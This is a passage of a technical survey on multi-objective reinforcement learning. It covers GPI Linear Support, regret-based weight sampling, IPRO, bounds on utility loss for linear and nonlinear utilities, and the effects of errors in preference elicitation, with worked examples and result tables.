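Alegre and colleagues argue that the upper bounds in optimistic linear support are often very loose, so the method spends training time on corners where there is little to gain. Their algorithm, GPI Linear Support, ranks corners by guaranteed gain instead. It calculates this gain with generalized policy improvement, which combines the learned policies into a new one.

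Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and makes one choice in each. The first room offers (6, 0) or (0, 2), and the second offers (2, 0) or (0, 6), written as (task return, safety return). One learned policy always takes the task option and gets a total return of (8, 0). Another always takes the safety option and gets (0, 8). With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, both policies have a utility of 4.

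In the first room, generalized policy improvement takes (6, 0), because following the safety policy afterwards gives a total of (6, 6) and a utility of 6. The robot gains 2 over either learned policy without further training. Optimistic linear support would estimate the possible gain at 4, because the line between the two known optimal values, both 8, passes through 8 at equal weights.

GPI Linear Support then works as follows:

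1. Train a policy at the weight vector that puts everything on the first objective.
2. Compute the corner weights of the learned set and leave out those already marked as finished. If none remain, return the set.
3. At each remaining corner, calculate how much the combined policy improves on the best learned policy, and choose the corner with the largest improvement.
4. Train at that corner, starting from the best learned policy there. Mark the corner as finished if the training meets its stopping criterion.
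5. Add the policy to the set, remove any policy that is no longer best at any weights, and go back to step 2.

Even when the guaranteed gain is zero, the algorithm trains at each unfinished corner, because a better policy may exist that can't be found by combining the learned ones.

Alegre and colleagues prove that if every finished training run comes within ε of the optimum at its own weights, the algorithm returns an ε-convex coverage set. The algorithm stops only when it has finished training at every corner weight of the current set, so the gap at each corner is at most ε. The largest gap over all weights lies at a corner, so the gap is at most ε at every weight, including untrained ones. Removing policies that aren't best at any weight doesn't change learned(w), so the bound still holds.

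The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, which limits the number of possible corners. If a convex coverage set needs infinitely many policies, the algorithm approaches it but may never reach it. The proof also assumes exact value vectors and a stopping criterion that certifies ε-optimality. Deep reinforcement learning generally provides no such certificate, so engineers who use it usually don't know ε.

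### The bound for a partial set

Training often has to stop before the algorithm has finished every corner weight. The earlier bound for generalized policy improvement still applies in that case: 2/(1 − γ) × (r_max × distance to the nearest trained weights + policy error).

If γ = 0.9, r_max = 1, the policies are perfectly trained, and the user's weights are 0.1 away from the nearest trained ones, the bound on the loss is 20 × 0.1 = 2.0. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to a fifth of that. A policy error of 0.05 would add another 1.0 to the bound.

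A short calculation explains the distance term. Let v be the best value vector for the user's weights w, and vᵢ the value vector of a policy that is optimal at weights wᵢ. Then

w·v − w·vᵢ = (w − wᵢ)·(v − vᵢ) + wᵢ·(v − vᵢ)

where the dot stands for the weighted sum. The last term can't be positive, because vᵢ is best at wᵢ. The other term is at most the distance between the weights times the distance between the value vectors. No value vector is longer than r_max/(1 − γ), so two of them are at most twice that far apart, which gives the factor 2/(1 − γ) × r_max.

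The bound is loose because it allows the two policies to have opposite returns, while policies trained at nearby weights usually have similar returns. In the five-policy example, no value vector is longer than 10, as with γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1. Suppose the only trained policy is D, trained at w₁ = 0.7, and the user has w₁ = 0.5. The weight vectors (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.28 apart, so the bound is 5.7, but the user loses only 0.5. Using the distance of 3.6 between the value vectors of C and D reduces the bound to 1.0.

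The same calculation also tightens the bound on the effect of policy error. If a trained policy falls short by 0.05 at its own weights, the last term is at most 0.05, so policy error adds at most 0.05 to the user's loss, rather than 1.0. The tighter bound also holds for generalized policy improvement, which does at least as well as any policy in the set if the agent knows the exact values of its learned policies.

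### Results in Deep Sea Treasure and Minecart

Alegre and colleagues first tested their algorithm on Deep Sea Treasure, the standard version of the submarine task. The map has ten treasures, and the submarine loses one point per time step. The best route to each treasure is optimal for some weights, so a complete set has ten value vectors. Each algorithm had a deliberately tight limit of 4,000 learning steps per iteration. They measured the maximum utility loss and the expected utility, averaging the latter over 100 evenly spaced weight vectors, and repeated each experiment with several random seeds.

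GPI Linear Support quickly reached a maximum utility loss close to zero. A version that also generated extra training data from a learned model of the environment improved even faster. Envelope, a method that trains at randomly chosen weights, varied widely between runs and ended with a higher loss. The methods ranked the same whether the agent followed its best learned policy or the combined policy.

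The other competing method, SFOLS, chooses its training weights by optimistic linear support and ended with a suboptimal set of policies. With so little training time, it often added policies that were not yet optimal at the weights they were trained on, which led to poor choices of weights to train on next.

For example, with the five policies, suppose training at w₁ = 0.5 stops early and returns a policy with value vector (6, 6) instead of C, and the algorithm treats that weight as finished. The next corner weights are w₁ = 0.4 and 0.6, where C ties with B and with D, so training there may return B and D. The (6, 6) policy is then not the best at any weight, and the algorithm drops it. The only remaining gap is at w₁ = 0.5, which the algorithm does not revisit, so C stays missing and the maximum utility loss stays at 0.5.

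GPI Linear Support avoids this as long as the stopping criterion is reliable. It keeps an unfinished corner as a candidate and starts the next run there from the best policy found so far. But if the criterion triggers too early, the algorithm marks the corner as finished and can miss C in the same way.

In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel, so there are three objectives. The cart's position, speed, direction and load vary continuously, so the algorithms need neural networks. Alegre and colleagues gave Envelope and SFOLS the same network architecture and hyperparameters as GPI Linear Support. GPI Linear Support again came close to zero maximum utility loss and did better than the other two. Envelope learned most slowly during the first ten iterations but had slightly higher expected utility than SFOLS by the end.

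These results agree with the theorem, although the neural networks in Minecart don't satisfy its assumptions. In a third test, with a simulated hopping robot, the optimal set was unknown, so Alegre and colleagues could not calculate the maximum utility loss and compared expected utility and the fronts instead. Their methods did better than an evolutionary algorithm that trained six agents and collected ten times as much experience.

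### Regret-based weight sampling

Training at evenly spaced weights is simpler, but it can waste most of the effort. In *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues (2024) give the example of a vehicle that trades path length against passenger comfort. Many evenly spaced weights produce almost the same path, and none produces a path in a large part of the front.

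Here the objectives are costs to be minimised instead of returns. The regret of a set of solutions at given weights is the extra cost of its best solution compared with the optimum, which is the coverage gap measured in costs. The aim is to choose at most K weight vectors so that the largest regret over all weights is as small as possible.

The algorithm starts with the solutions that are best on each single objective. The weights for these solutions are the vertices of a region that contains every possible weight vector. For each region, a linear programme finds the weights at which the regret could be largest and an upper bound on that regret, using the same kind of straight line as optimistic linear support. The algorithm solves the planning problem at the weights with the highest bound, splits the region there, and repeats. It can stop after K solutions or once the highest bound falls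 below a chosen ε. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the true front.

Botros and colleagues tested the method on path planning with randomly placed goals. They estimated the maximum regret from 1,000 random weight vectors, so the true maximum may be slightly higher. The table gives averages over the test problems. The adaptive weighted sum, an existing method, adds solutions where the front has its largest gaps.

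| Objectives | Solutions | Evenly spread weights | Adaptive weighted sum | Regret-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

With three objectives, adding 15 evenly spread solutions reduced the regret only from 0.66 to 0.51. Regret-based sampling had a regret of 0.13 with eight solutions.

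The guarantee requires an exact solver. Botros and colleagues also tested a routing problem with 20 robots and 20 sites, which they could solve only approximately. After three iterations, their algorithm made no further progress because it wrongly concluded that it could not improve, so evenly spread weights eventually did better. SFOLS fails in a similar way. A modified version of the original algorithm compares each region with the best solutions found so far and keeps exploring when the limits reach zero. With the stronger of two approximate solvers, its 7 solutions did as well as 22 from evenly spread weights.

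If the solver always returns a solution whose cost is within a factor α of the optimum, the modified version's cost for any user is at most α(1 + β) times the optimum, where β is the largest regret limit relative to the cost of the solutions found. With α = 1.1 and β = 0.05, the cost is at most 15.5% above the optimum.

When the designers know which weights are likely, Botros and colleagues multiply each region's regret limit by the probability that the user's weights lie in it, and train where the product is highest. Their claim that the largest product is an upper bound on the regret at any weights times the probability density there is not generally true. Suppose w₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the density is 1, and a region of width 0.1 has a regret limit of 1. The product is 0.1, but the regret times the density may be 0.9 inside the region. However, the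 user's average regret is at most the sum of these products over all regions.

### How many policies a given ε needs

In the five-policy example, one can check every possible subset. The table gives the smallest maximum utility loss for each size of set.

| Number of policies | Best choice | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 3 |
| 2 | B and D (among others) | 1 |
| 3 | A, C and E | 0.5 |
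| 4 | A, B, D and E (among others) | 0.5 |
| 5 | all | 0 |

The set without C has one more policy than the set of A, C and E, but its guarantee is no better. A designer who accepts ε = 0.5 needs only three policies.

When the front has a finite number of corners, as here, zero regret (ε = 0) can be reached with only as many policies as are uniquely best for some weight. Botros and colleagues claim that their algorithm reaches zero regret with that many solutions, but it can need more. Suppose B did not exist. After the algorithm finds A, E and C, the possible gap is 1.2 at both w₁ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.7. If it tries 0.3 first, it finds nothing new. It has then used four runs, as many as there are policies, but still lacks D, which leaves a regret of 0.5.

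If the front is a smooth curve, no finite set has zero loss, but a small set can come close. A policy that is optimal at its own weights loses very little at nearby weights, because its utility line touches best(w) there without crossing it. For two objectives, the loss grows with the square of the distance between weights. If M is the largest second derivative of best(w) with respect to w₁, then about

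√(M/(8ε))

evenly spaced policies, rounded up, are enough.

Suppose the front is a quarter circle of radius 10. Then best(w) = 10√(w₁² + (1 − w₁)²), and M is about 28. Six policies are enough for ε = 0.1, and 60 for ε = 0.001. With γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, the bound for partial sets guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if every user's weights are within 0.005 of trained ones, which would take 142 policies.

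The number of policies needed for a given ε grows quickly with the number of objectives. With m objectives, the weights vary in m − 1 independent directions, so for a smooth front the number of policies grows roughly as (1/ε)^((m−1)/2). Reducing ε by a factor of ten takes about 3 times as many policies with two objectives, 10 times as many with three, and 32 times as many with four. In the path-planning results, regret with three and four objectives fell faster than this as solutions were added, but those tests cover only small sets.

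*Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how smooth the front is. It uses a fixed grid of weights, with neighbouring values of each weight a factor of √(1 + ε) apart. If the solver is within a factor α of the optimum at each grid point, the resulting set contains a solution within a factor (1 + ε)α of the optimum for every weight vector. This works because rounding a user's weights to the grid changes the utility of any solution by only a small factor, so a near-optimal solution for the rounded weights is also near-optimal for the user's weights. With ε = 0.1, the grid factor is about 1.05, and covering every ratio of two weights from 1:100 to 100:1 takes about 190 grid points. The solver may return the same solution at many of them, so the final set can be much smaller.

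A larger set can also slow the selection phase. Botros and colleagues simulated users who repeatedly chose between two paths while an algorithm learned their weights. The algorithm learned slightly more slowly from larger sets. It learned better from regret-based sets than from evenly spread ones, which sometimes contained no path close to the user's optimum. In those cases, asking more questions could not have helped.

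## Guarantees of an approximate Pareto front for nonlinear utilities

An ε-convex coverage set limits the loss only for users with linear utilities. In the five-policy example without C, no such user loses more than 0.5. But a user who cares only about the worse of the two returns, with utility min(v₁, v₂), would get 7 from C but gets only 4 from B or D, and so loses 3. To limit the loss for such users, the learned set has to come close to every point on the Pareto front.

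### Additive and multiplicative closeness

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond et al., 2025) defines a τ-Pareto front as a set that has, for each point on the true front, a member within τ of it on every objective. Without C, the nearest learned policies to it are B and D. B is 3 lower than C on the task return and 2 higher on the safety return, while D is 2 higher on the task return and 3 lower on the safety return. The larger difference is 3, so the four remaining policies form a 3-Pareto front.

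Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, in *On the Approximability of Trade-Offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (2000), used a multiplicative version. For each point v on the front, the set must contain a v′ with

(1 + ε) × v′ᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every objective i

Without C, B's task return of 4 must be multiplied by 1.75 to reach 7, so ε is 0.75. The guarantee also holds for any increasing utility that doubles when all returns double, such as a weighted sum or the minimum, so the user gets at least 1/(1 + ε) of the best utility. For the minimum, this bound is 7/1.75 = 4, which is exactly B's utility.

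The multiplicative version suits returns that span several orders of magnitude. Suppose two returns both lie between 1 and 100, and ε is 0.1. Powers of 1.1 divide the range of the first return into 49 intervals. In each interval, the policy with the highest second return can replace the others, so 49 policies are enough. However, the definition needs positive returns, and ε changes when a constant is added to every return. Adding 10 in the five-policy example lowers ε from 0.75 to 0.21 but leaves τ at 3. The additive version is a better fit for many reinforcement learning tasks because they have negative returns, such as those for fuel used or time spent.

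### The loss is at most Λτ

Let f be the policy with the highest true utility on the whole front. A τ-Pareto front contains a policy p whose value vector is within τ of f's on every objective. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant Λ, the utilities of f and p differ by at most Λτ. The best policy in the set is at least as good as p, so

coverage gap ≤ Λτ

With an elicitation error of δ and an error of η in the reported values, the total loss is at most Λτ + 2δ + 2Λη.

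The proof assumes increasing utility only to ensure that no policy off the front is better than f. The minimum of the returns is a borderline case because it can stay the same when one return improves. At least one of the policies that maximize it still lies on the front, which is enough for the proof.

For increasing utilities, the bound still holds if we replace the distance with the shortfall, the largest amount by which p is lower than f on any objective. This can tighten the bound because it ignores objectives on which p is better. Suppose the learned set lacks E instead of C. D is the closest policy, but its safety return is 4 and E's is 0, so τ is 4. D is worse than E only on the task return, by 1, so the loss is at most 1 for an increasing utility with Λ = 1.

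In that form it can't be improved. For any missing policy with value vector c, consider the utility

min(v₁ − c₁, v₂ − c₂)

This utility has Λ = 1. The missing policy scores 0, and each learned policy scores minus its shortfall from c, so the user loses exactly the smallest shortfall in the learned set. When C is missing, the utility is min(v₁, v₂) − 7, so the user who cares about the worse return loses the full 3. With a linear utility at equal weights, the loss is only 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, because B's extra 2 on safety partly offsets the missing 3 on the task.

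With steeper utilities, the loss is usually much smaller than the bound. Suppose a user adds the two returns and deducts 4 for every unit by which the safety return is below 7. Lowering both returns by 1 in that range reduces the utility by 6, so Λ is 6 and the bound without C is 18. The user values C at 14 and B at 13, so the actual loss is 1.

### Mixing policies

An equal mixture of B and D has expected returns of (6.5, 6.5), so the user with utility min(v₁, v₂) loses 0.5 instead of 3.

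This is the same as the largest loss for linear utilities, for the following reason. Let c be any point on the front, and suppose the learned set is an ε-convex coverage set. For every weight vector, some policy in the set has a weighted return at most ε below c's. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single mixture of the policies achieves this for all weight vectors at once. These include the vectors that put all the weight on one objective, so the mixture falls at most ε short of c in each objective, and any increasing utility loses at most Λε.

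With mixing, the guarantees from linear support extend to nonlinear utilities without further training. But in any single run the robot follows either B or D, and the lower of its expected returns is 4.

Designers who need a deterministic policy can't use this shortcut. For them, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. This method can reach every point on the front, including those that linear utilities miss.

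### Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation

Röpke and colleagues' algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), uses a similar function. It finds policies one at a time and, after each one, calculates how far the set can still be from the true front.

IPRO first maximises each objective separately. The best returns form an ideal point, (10, 10) in the five-policy example, which no policy can exceed on any objective. Minimising each objective gives a lower corner, here (0, 0). The whole front lies in the box between these two points.

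The policies found so far rule out much of the box. We can ignore any point that a found policy matches or beats on every objective, and no policy can reach a point that beats a found policy on every objective, because the found policy is optimal. IPRO describes the remaining, unexplored region by two lists of corners, the lower bounds and the upper bounds. Any undiscovered point on the front lies above some lower bound and below some upper bound.

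Each iteration has three steps:

1. Pick a lower bound, preferring one with a large unexplored region above it.
2. Pass it to a Pareto oracle, a subroutine that looks for an optimal policy at least τ above that point on every objective.
3. If the oracle returns a policy, add it to the set and update the bounds on both sides. If there is no such policy, close the region above the lower bound.

The error certificate is the largest distance from any upper bound to the nearest found policy. IPRO stops when the certificate is at most τ. Here is a run on the five policies with τ = 1, where the last column gives the largest distance from any of the five to the nearest one found:

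| Query above | Policy found | Error certificate | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | E and A | 10 | 7 |
| (0, 0) | C | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 7) | B | 3 | 3 |
| (7, 0) | D | 2 | 0 |
| (4, 7) | none | 2 | 0 |
| (7, 4) | none | 1 | 0 |

Once C is found, two rectangles remain unexplored, one from (0, 7) to (7, 10) and the other from (7, 0) to (10, 7). Their upper corners are each 3 away from C, so the certificate is 3. A designer who accepts τ = 3 can stop with A, C and E. For increasing utilities with Λ = 1, the certificate guarantees a loss of at most 3. The worst case is actually 2, because C falls short of B and of D by 2.

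### What a failed query proves

Röpke and colleagues prove that the actual error never exceeds the certificate and that the returned set is a τ-Pareto front. Their proof has a gap in the case where the oracle finds no policy. Suppose the front consists of (0, 10), (0.5, 5) and (10, 0), and τ is 1. After finding the two extreme policies, IPRO queries the oracle for a policy above (0, 0). No policy reaches 1 on both objectives, so IPRO closes the whole region and stops. The missing policy, (0.5, 5), is 5 away from (0, 10) on the safety return, so the returned set is not a 1-Pareto front.

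According to the proof, which Röpke repeats in revised form in his dissertation, some found policy is at most τ worse than the missed one on every objective. This limits the shortfall, but it is then treated in the proof as a limit on the distance. For users with increasing utilities, a limit on the shortfall is enough. In this example, (0, 10) is 0.5 lower on the task return and better on safety, so a user with Λ = 1 loses at most 0.5.

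With two objectives, the shortfall from every missed policy is at most τ when IPRO stops, so the Λτ bound still holds. With more objectives, the same is true if IPRO continues until no lower bounds remain and its box extends at least τ below the worst returns on the front. This is because, if a missed policy's returns are lowered by τ on every objective, either a found policy matches the lowered point or the point lies above a lower bound whose query should have succeeded.

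### How many iterations it takes

Let kⱼ be the range of objective j divided by τ, rounded up. Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO needs at most

k₁ × k₂ × … − (k₁ − 1) × (k₂ − 1) × …

iterations. With a range of 10 on each objective and τ = 1, the limit is 100 − 81 = 19 for two objectives, 1,000 − 729 = 271 for three and 3,439 for four.

The formula comes from dividing the box into cells with sides of length τ. In the worst case, every query finds a policy in a new cell, and no cell with a policy can lie above another on every objective. The largest such collection has as many cells as the upper faces of the box, which is the total number of cells minus the number in a box one cell shorter in each direction. The run above took five queries, well below the worst case of 19.

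Reducing τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the limit from 19 to 199 for two objectives and from 271 to 29,701 for three. Covering linear utilities takes far fewer policies. On the quarter-circle front, six policies were enough for linear utilities at a tolerance of 0.1, but keeping the shortfall below 0.1 for nonlinear utilities with deterministic policies takes nearly 40. At 0.001, linear utilities need 60 policies and nonlinear utilities need almost 3,800.

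A steeper utility raises the maximum number of iterations, because a designer who wants to keep the loss within L needs τ = L/Λ. If L is 3 and Λ is 6, τ is 0.5, and the maximum is 39 iterations for two objectives and 1,141 for three.

### The oracle

In the experiments, the oracle scales a policy's gain over the given point on each objective by that objective's range. The policy's score is the smallest scaled gain plus ρ times the sum of the scaled gains, where ρ is a small number.

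The extra term breaks ties. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 2) have the same smallest gain over (0, 0), but (1, 2) has the higher sum. The term can also make the oracle return a policy outside the target region. With ρ = 0.1 and no scaling, (−0.1, 10) scores −0.1 + 0.99 = 0.89 and (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.6, so the oracle would choose the first even though only the second is above (0, 0). Maximising the sum of the rewards with the target as a set of constraints avoids this.

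The guarantees assume that the oracle makes no mistakes. For stochastic policies in a known, finite problem, an exact oracle can run in polynomial time. For deterministic policies with memory, finding one that beats a given point is NP-hard, so Röpke and colleagues train neural networks instead. If the network later finds a policy in a region that IPRO has closed, IPRO replays its earlier steps with the correction.

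Some mistakes go undetected. Suppose the query above (0, 7) fails in the five-policy run even though B is there. IPRO then permanently closes the region and ends with a certificate of 1, although every policy it found falls short of B by at least 2.

The certificate can also be far too pessimistic. With τ = 0, the oracle only has to return policies that no other policy beats on every objective, and IPRO approaches the true front in the limit. In an example from Röpke, with the range set to 10, the extreme policies are at (10, 0) and (0, 10), and one undiscovered optimal policy is at (5, 5). All other policies are at (5, y) with y less than 5. IPRO may find ever higher values of y without reaching 5. The actual error then shrinks to zero, but the upper bound stays at (5, 10), so the certificate never falls below 5.

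### Results in three test problems

Röpke and colleagues combined IPRO with DQN, which learns the values of actions, and with the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. They compared these combinations with Pareto Conditioned Networks and with two methods designed for linear utilities, GPI Linear Support and Envelope. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

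To measure maximum utility loss, they sampled increasing, piecewise-linear utility functions. They divided each objective's range into six cells, drew random slopes between 0 and 5, added them up, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. This procedure favours risk-averse functions.

They also needed a reference front, so they pooled the final fronts of all methods and runs. The pooled front leaves out any policy that every method missed, which makes the measured loss too low. In a random environment, lucky estimates in the pooled front could make the measured loss too high.

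The table gives the mean ε distance, which is the largest distance from any point on the pooled front to the nearest policy in the learned set:

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI Linear Support | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
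| Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

In this version of Deep Sea Treasure, unlike the one in Alegre and colleagues' experiments, some treasures are not optimal for any weights, so GPI Linear Support and Envelope can't be expected to find them. IPRO with PPO or DQN found the complete front, as did Pareto Conditioned Networks. IPRO usually needed more training data than Pareto Conditioned Networks because it learns one policy per iteration instead of many at once.

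MO-Reacher has four objectives, the distances to four balls arranged in a circle. IPRO's policy-gradient versions came closest to the pooled front, but again used more training data than the other methods.

IPRO with DQN did poorly in both Minecart and MO-Reacher. When it chooses an action, it applies the scoring function to the reward collected so far in the current run, whereas the theory uses the expected reward. The two can differ in Minecart, which has random outcomes, but MO-Reacher is deterministic, so this can't be the whole explanation.

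These experiments provide little evidence about the error certificate. The tolerance was 0 in Deep Sea Treasure and 10⁻¹⁵ in the other two problems. With Minecart's ranges, a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ gives a limit of about 10³³ iterations. The results instead show how well the search works with a limited budget.

### When distance and utility loss disagree

In Minecart, the two methods for linear utilities, GPI Linear Support and Envelope, had the best ε distance, at 0.42. IPRO with A2C or PPO had a lower maximum utility loss than all the competing methods, even though the front in Minecart is convex by design, which should have given GPI Linear Support and Envelope an advantage.

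One possible reason is that the objectives have different units. The box for Minecart runs from −1 to 1.5 for each kind of ore and from −200 to 0 for fuel. The ε distance treats one unit of fuel like one unit of ore, but the sampled utilities run from 0 to 1 over the whole box. A gap of 0.42 is about a sixth of the range for ore and about 0.2% for fuel.

For example, suppose the two objectives are one kind of ore and fuel, and the best policy has returns of (1.0, −10). One learned set offers (0.6, −10), at a distance of 0.4, and another offers (1.0, −11), at a distance of 1. If the utility scales each objective by its range and weights them equally, one unit of ore is worth 0.2 and one unit of fuel 0.0025. The first set then loses 0.08 in utility and the second only 0.0025, even though the first is closer to the best policy.

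The Λτ bound has the same weakness, since it multiplies the steepest combined change by the largest difference. A better bound keeps the objectives apart. Let Λᵢ be the most that utility can change per unit of objective i, and τᵢ the shortfall on that objective. Then

coverage gap ≤ Λ₁τ₁ + Λ₂τ₂ + …

In the ore and fuel example, this gives exactly 0.08 and 0.0025. The original bound gives 0.08 and 0.20, so it ranks the sets in the wrong order.

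The two measures can also disagree because the ε distance counts differences in the user's favour, as with D and the missing E, and because it is set by the worst point on the front, even if few of the sampled utilities would select that point. Röpke and colleagues don't break the distances down by objective, so it is unclear which of these causes the reversal.

### Utilities without a guarantee

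The Λτ bound needs a finite Λ, which a utility with a jump, such as a pass mark for safety, does not have. A policy can miss the mark by an arbitrarily small amount, so no τ above zero limits the loss.

The bound also fails if utility is not increasing, because the best policy may then lie off the front. Suppose the five-policy example also has a policy F with returns (7, 6). C dominates F, so a learning algorithm discards F. But a user who wants a safety return of 6, perhaps because a more cautious robot gets in people's way, could have the utility v₁ − 2|v₂ − 6|. This utility is 7 for F, 5 for C and D, and less for the other policies. The user loses 2 even though the learned set contains the whole front and τ is 0. The coverage gap does not include this loss, because it compares the learned set only with the front.

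Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, built six small design problems to test whether the Pareto front always contains the best choice. Each problem has two performance measures and one or two people with preferences about them. Maximising or minimising each measure gives four possible fronts. In three of the six problems, the best design was on none of them.

In one of these problems, the possible designs fill a rectangle, so each front is a single corner. The person wants the first measure as low as possible and the second at a target value in the middle of its range, so the best design is on the left edge, between two corners. In another problem, the designs fill a disc and the person has a target for both measures, so the best design is inside the disc, but the four fronts together cover only its boundary.

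The remaining failure involves two people who disagree about the first measure. One wants more of it, with diminishing returns, and the other wants less, with a dislike that grows at an increasing rate. Although each preference is monotonic, their sum is not. If the preferences are √x and −x², for instance, the sum is highest at x ≈ 0.4. Both people also have the same target for the second measure, so the best design is again inside the disc. When Özer and Wolfert made the conflicting preferences linear, the best design moved to the boundary and one of the fronts contained it.

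They point out that three failures out of six constructed problems are not an estimate of how often such failures happen in practice. They recommend their own method, which combines everyone's preferences first and then searches all possible designs. That method finds the best design by construction, but it needs the preferences before the search, and a designer who learns a set of policies first does not have them at that point.

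A designer who suspects there is a target for some quantity but doesn't know its value can include that quantity twice, once to maximise and once to minimise. One policy then dominates another only if both have the same value of that quantity, so the front keeps a good policy for every possible target. In the example with a range of 10 and τ = 1, the extra objective raises the limit on IPRO's iterations from 19 to 271. If every objective might have a target and is included twice, no policy dominates any other with different returns, and the learned set has to come within τ of every achievable value vector.

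## How an error in the elicited utility becomes a loss

When the reported value vectors are exact, the selection loss is at most 2δ, where δ is the largest error of the elicited utility on the learned set. This bound can be loose because the largest error may occur on a policy that nobody would choose. For linear utilities, a sharper bound uses only the selected policy and the policy in the learned set that is best under the true utility.

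### A bound from the two policies involved

Let v_best be the value vector of the best policy in the learned set at the true weights w, and v_chosen that of the policy selected with the elicited weights ŵ. The selection loss is w·(v_best − v_chosen). The chosen policy has the highest elicited utility, so ŵ·(v_chosen − v_best) is zero or more. Adding this quantity to the loss gives

selection loss ≤ (w − ŵ)·(v_best − v_chosen)

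The right-hand side is the weight error times the difference between the two policies. It exceeds the loss by the chosen policy's lead over the other policy under the elicited utility.

In the example without C, the true w₁ is 0.45 and the elicited w₁ is 0.55, so the selection phase picks D although B is better. The actual loss is 0.5. The weight error is (−0.1, 0.1) and B minus D is (−5, 5), which gives a bound of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The 2δ bound is 2.0. The tighter bound exceeds the loss by 0.5, which is D's elicited margin over B.

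The bound is exact when the margin is zero. Suppose all five policies are present, the true w₁ is 0.5 and the elicited w₁ is 0.6. C and D then tie. If the selection phase picks D, the bound is (−0.1, 0.1)·(−2, 3) = 0.5, which equals the user's loss.

The product also shrinks faster than 2δ as the weights improve. On a smooth front, a small weight error leads to a policy close to the right one, so the bound multiplies two small numbers. Here are the figures for the quarter-circle front of radius 10, for a user whose true w₁ is 0.5:

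| Elicited w₁ | Actual loss | Weight error times policy difference | 2δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.01 | 2.18 | 6.0 |

The best utility for this user is 7.07, and an error of 0.1 in w₁ reduces it by about 2%. With a finite set of policies, the loss doesn't change so smoothly, because a small error can switch the choice to a policy far away.

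### Errors that leave the choice unchanged

Adding a constant to the elicited utility causes no loss, like the simulator's uniform error in the safety returns, because the selection phase only compares policies. If the constant is 100, the bound 2δ is 200, but the user loses nothing. Multiplying the elicited utility by a positive number also causes no loss, because it scales every difference between policies by the same factor and so keeps their ranking the same.

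Any transformation of the utility that preserves the order of the policies leaves the selected policy unchanged. Squaring a positive utility does this if the utility is applied to the expected return. If the user instead cares about the average utility over runs, squaring changes how much a very good run can make up for a bad one, so only rescaling by a positive factor and adding a constant are guaranteed to preserve the order.

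We can therefore compute δ after choosing the scale and constant that make it smallest. In the example without C, multiplying the elicited utility by 5/7 and adding 10/7 reduces the largest error from 1.00 to 0.86, and the bound from 2.0 to 1.7. The bound of 1.0 from the two policies involved is still tighter, because it does not depend on the errors at A and E.

Rescaling all the weights together is harmless too, since (0.9, 1.1) selects the same policy as (0.45, 0.55). But rescaling a single objective can change the selected policy. If an engineer changes the unit of the task return so that its values double, but keeps the weights at 0.45 and 0.55, the effective weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.55, which corresponds to a w₁ of 0.62. The user then gets D instead of C and loses 0.75, although nobody misjudged the user's preferences.

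### Why the distance between weights misleads

A wrong weight on an objective causes a loss only if the policies differ on that objective. The distance between w and ŵ, a natural measure of the quality of an elicitation, does not account for this. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) ran into the problem in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* when they tried to prove that their elicitation method works.

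Their method learns a user's linear weights from comparisons of policies. The environment is known, the rewards are never negative, and there is a "do nothing" policy that earns zero on every objective, such as staying at home instead of commuting. The user names the better of two policies if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold t, and otherwise answers that they are indistinguishable. The method has four steps:

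1. Compute the best policy for each objective alone and ask the user to compare these policies. The winner becomes the benchmark.
2. Without asking the user, add further policies whose value vectors point in new directions, until the collection spans every direction in which value vectors can vary. Shao and colleagues call these the basis policies.
3. For each of the other basis policies, find the ratio of its utility to the benchmark's.
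4. Solve the resulting linear equations for the weights, and compute the best policy for them.

A comparison shows which policy is better but not by how much, so the third step uses a lottery that runs the benchmark with probability α and otherwise does nothing. The lottery's utility is α times the benchmark's. The method adjusts α until the user has no preference between the lottery and another basis policy, and that α is the ratio of the basis policy's utility to the benchmark's.

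In the five-policy example with a true w₁ of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.1, the best policies for single objectives are E, with utility 4.5, and A, with utility 5.5. A becomes the benchmark, and E is the only other basis policy needed. The true ratio of E's utility to A's is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82, and the user's preference for A already shows that this ratio can't be much above 1. The method repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1, trying α = 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.8125. The last lottery has utility 4.47, which the user can't tell from E's 4.5. After five comparisons in all, the estimate of w₁ is 0.8125/1.8125 = 0.448, and the user gets C.

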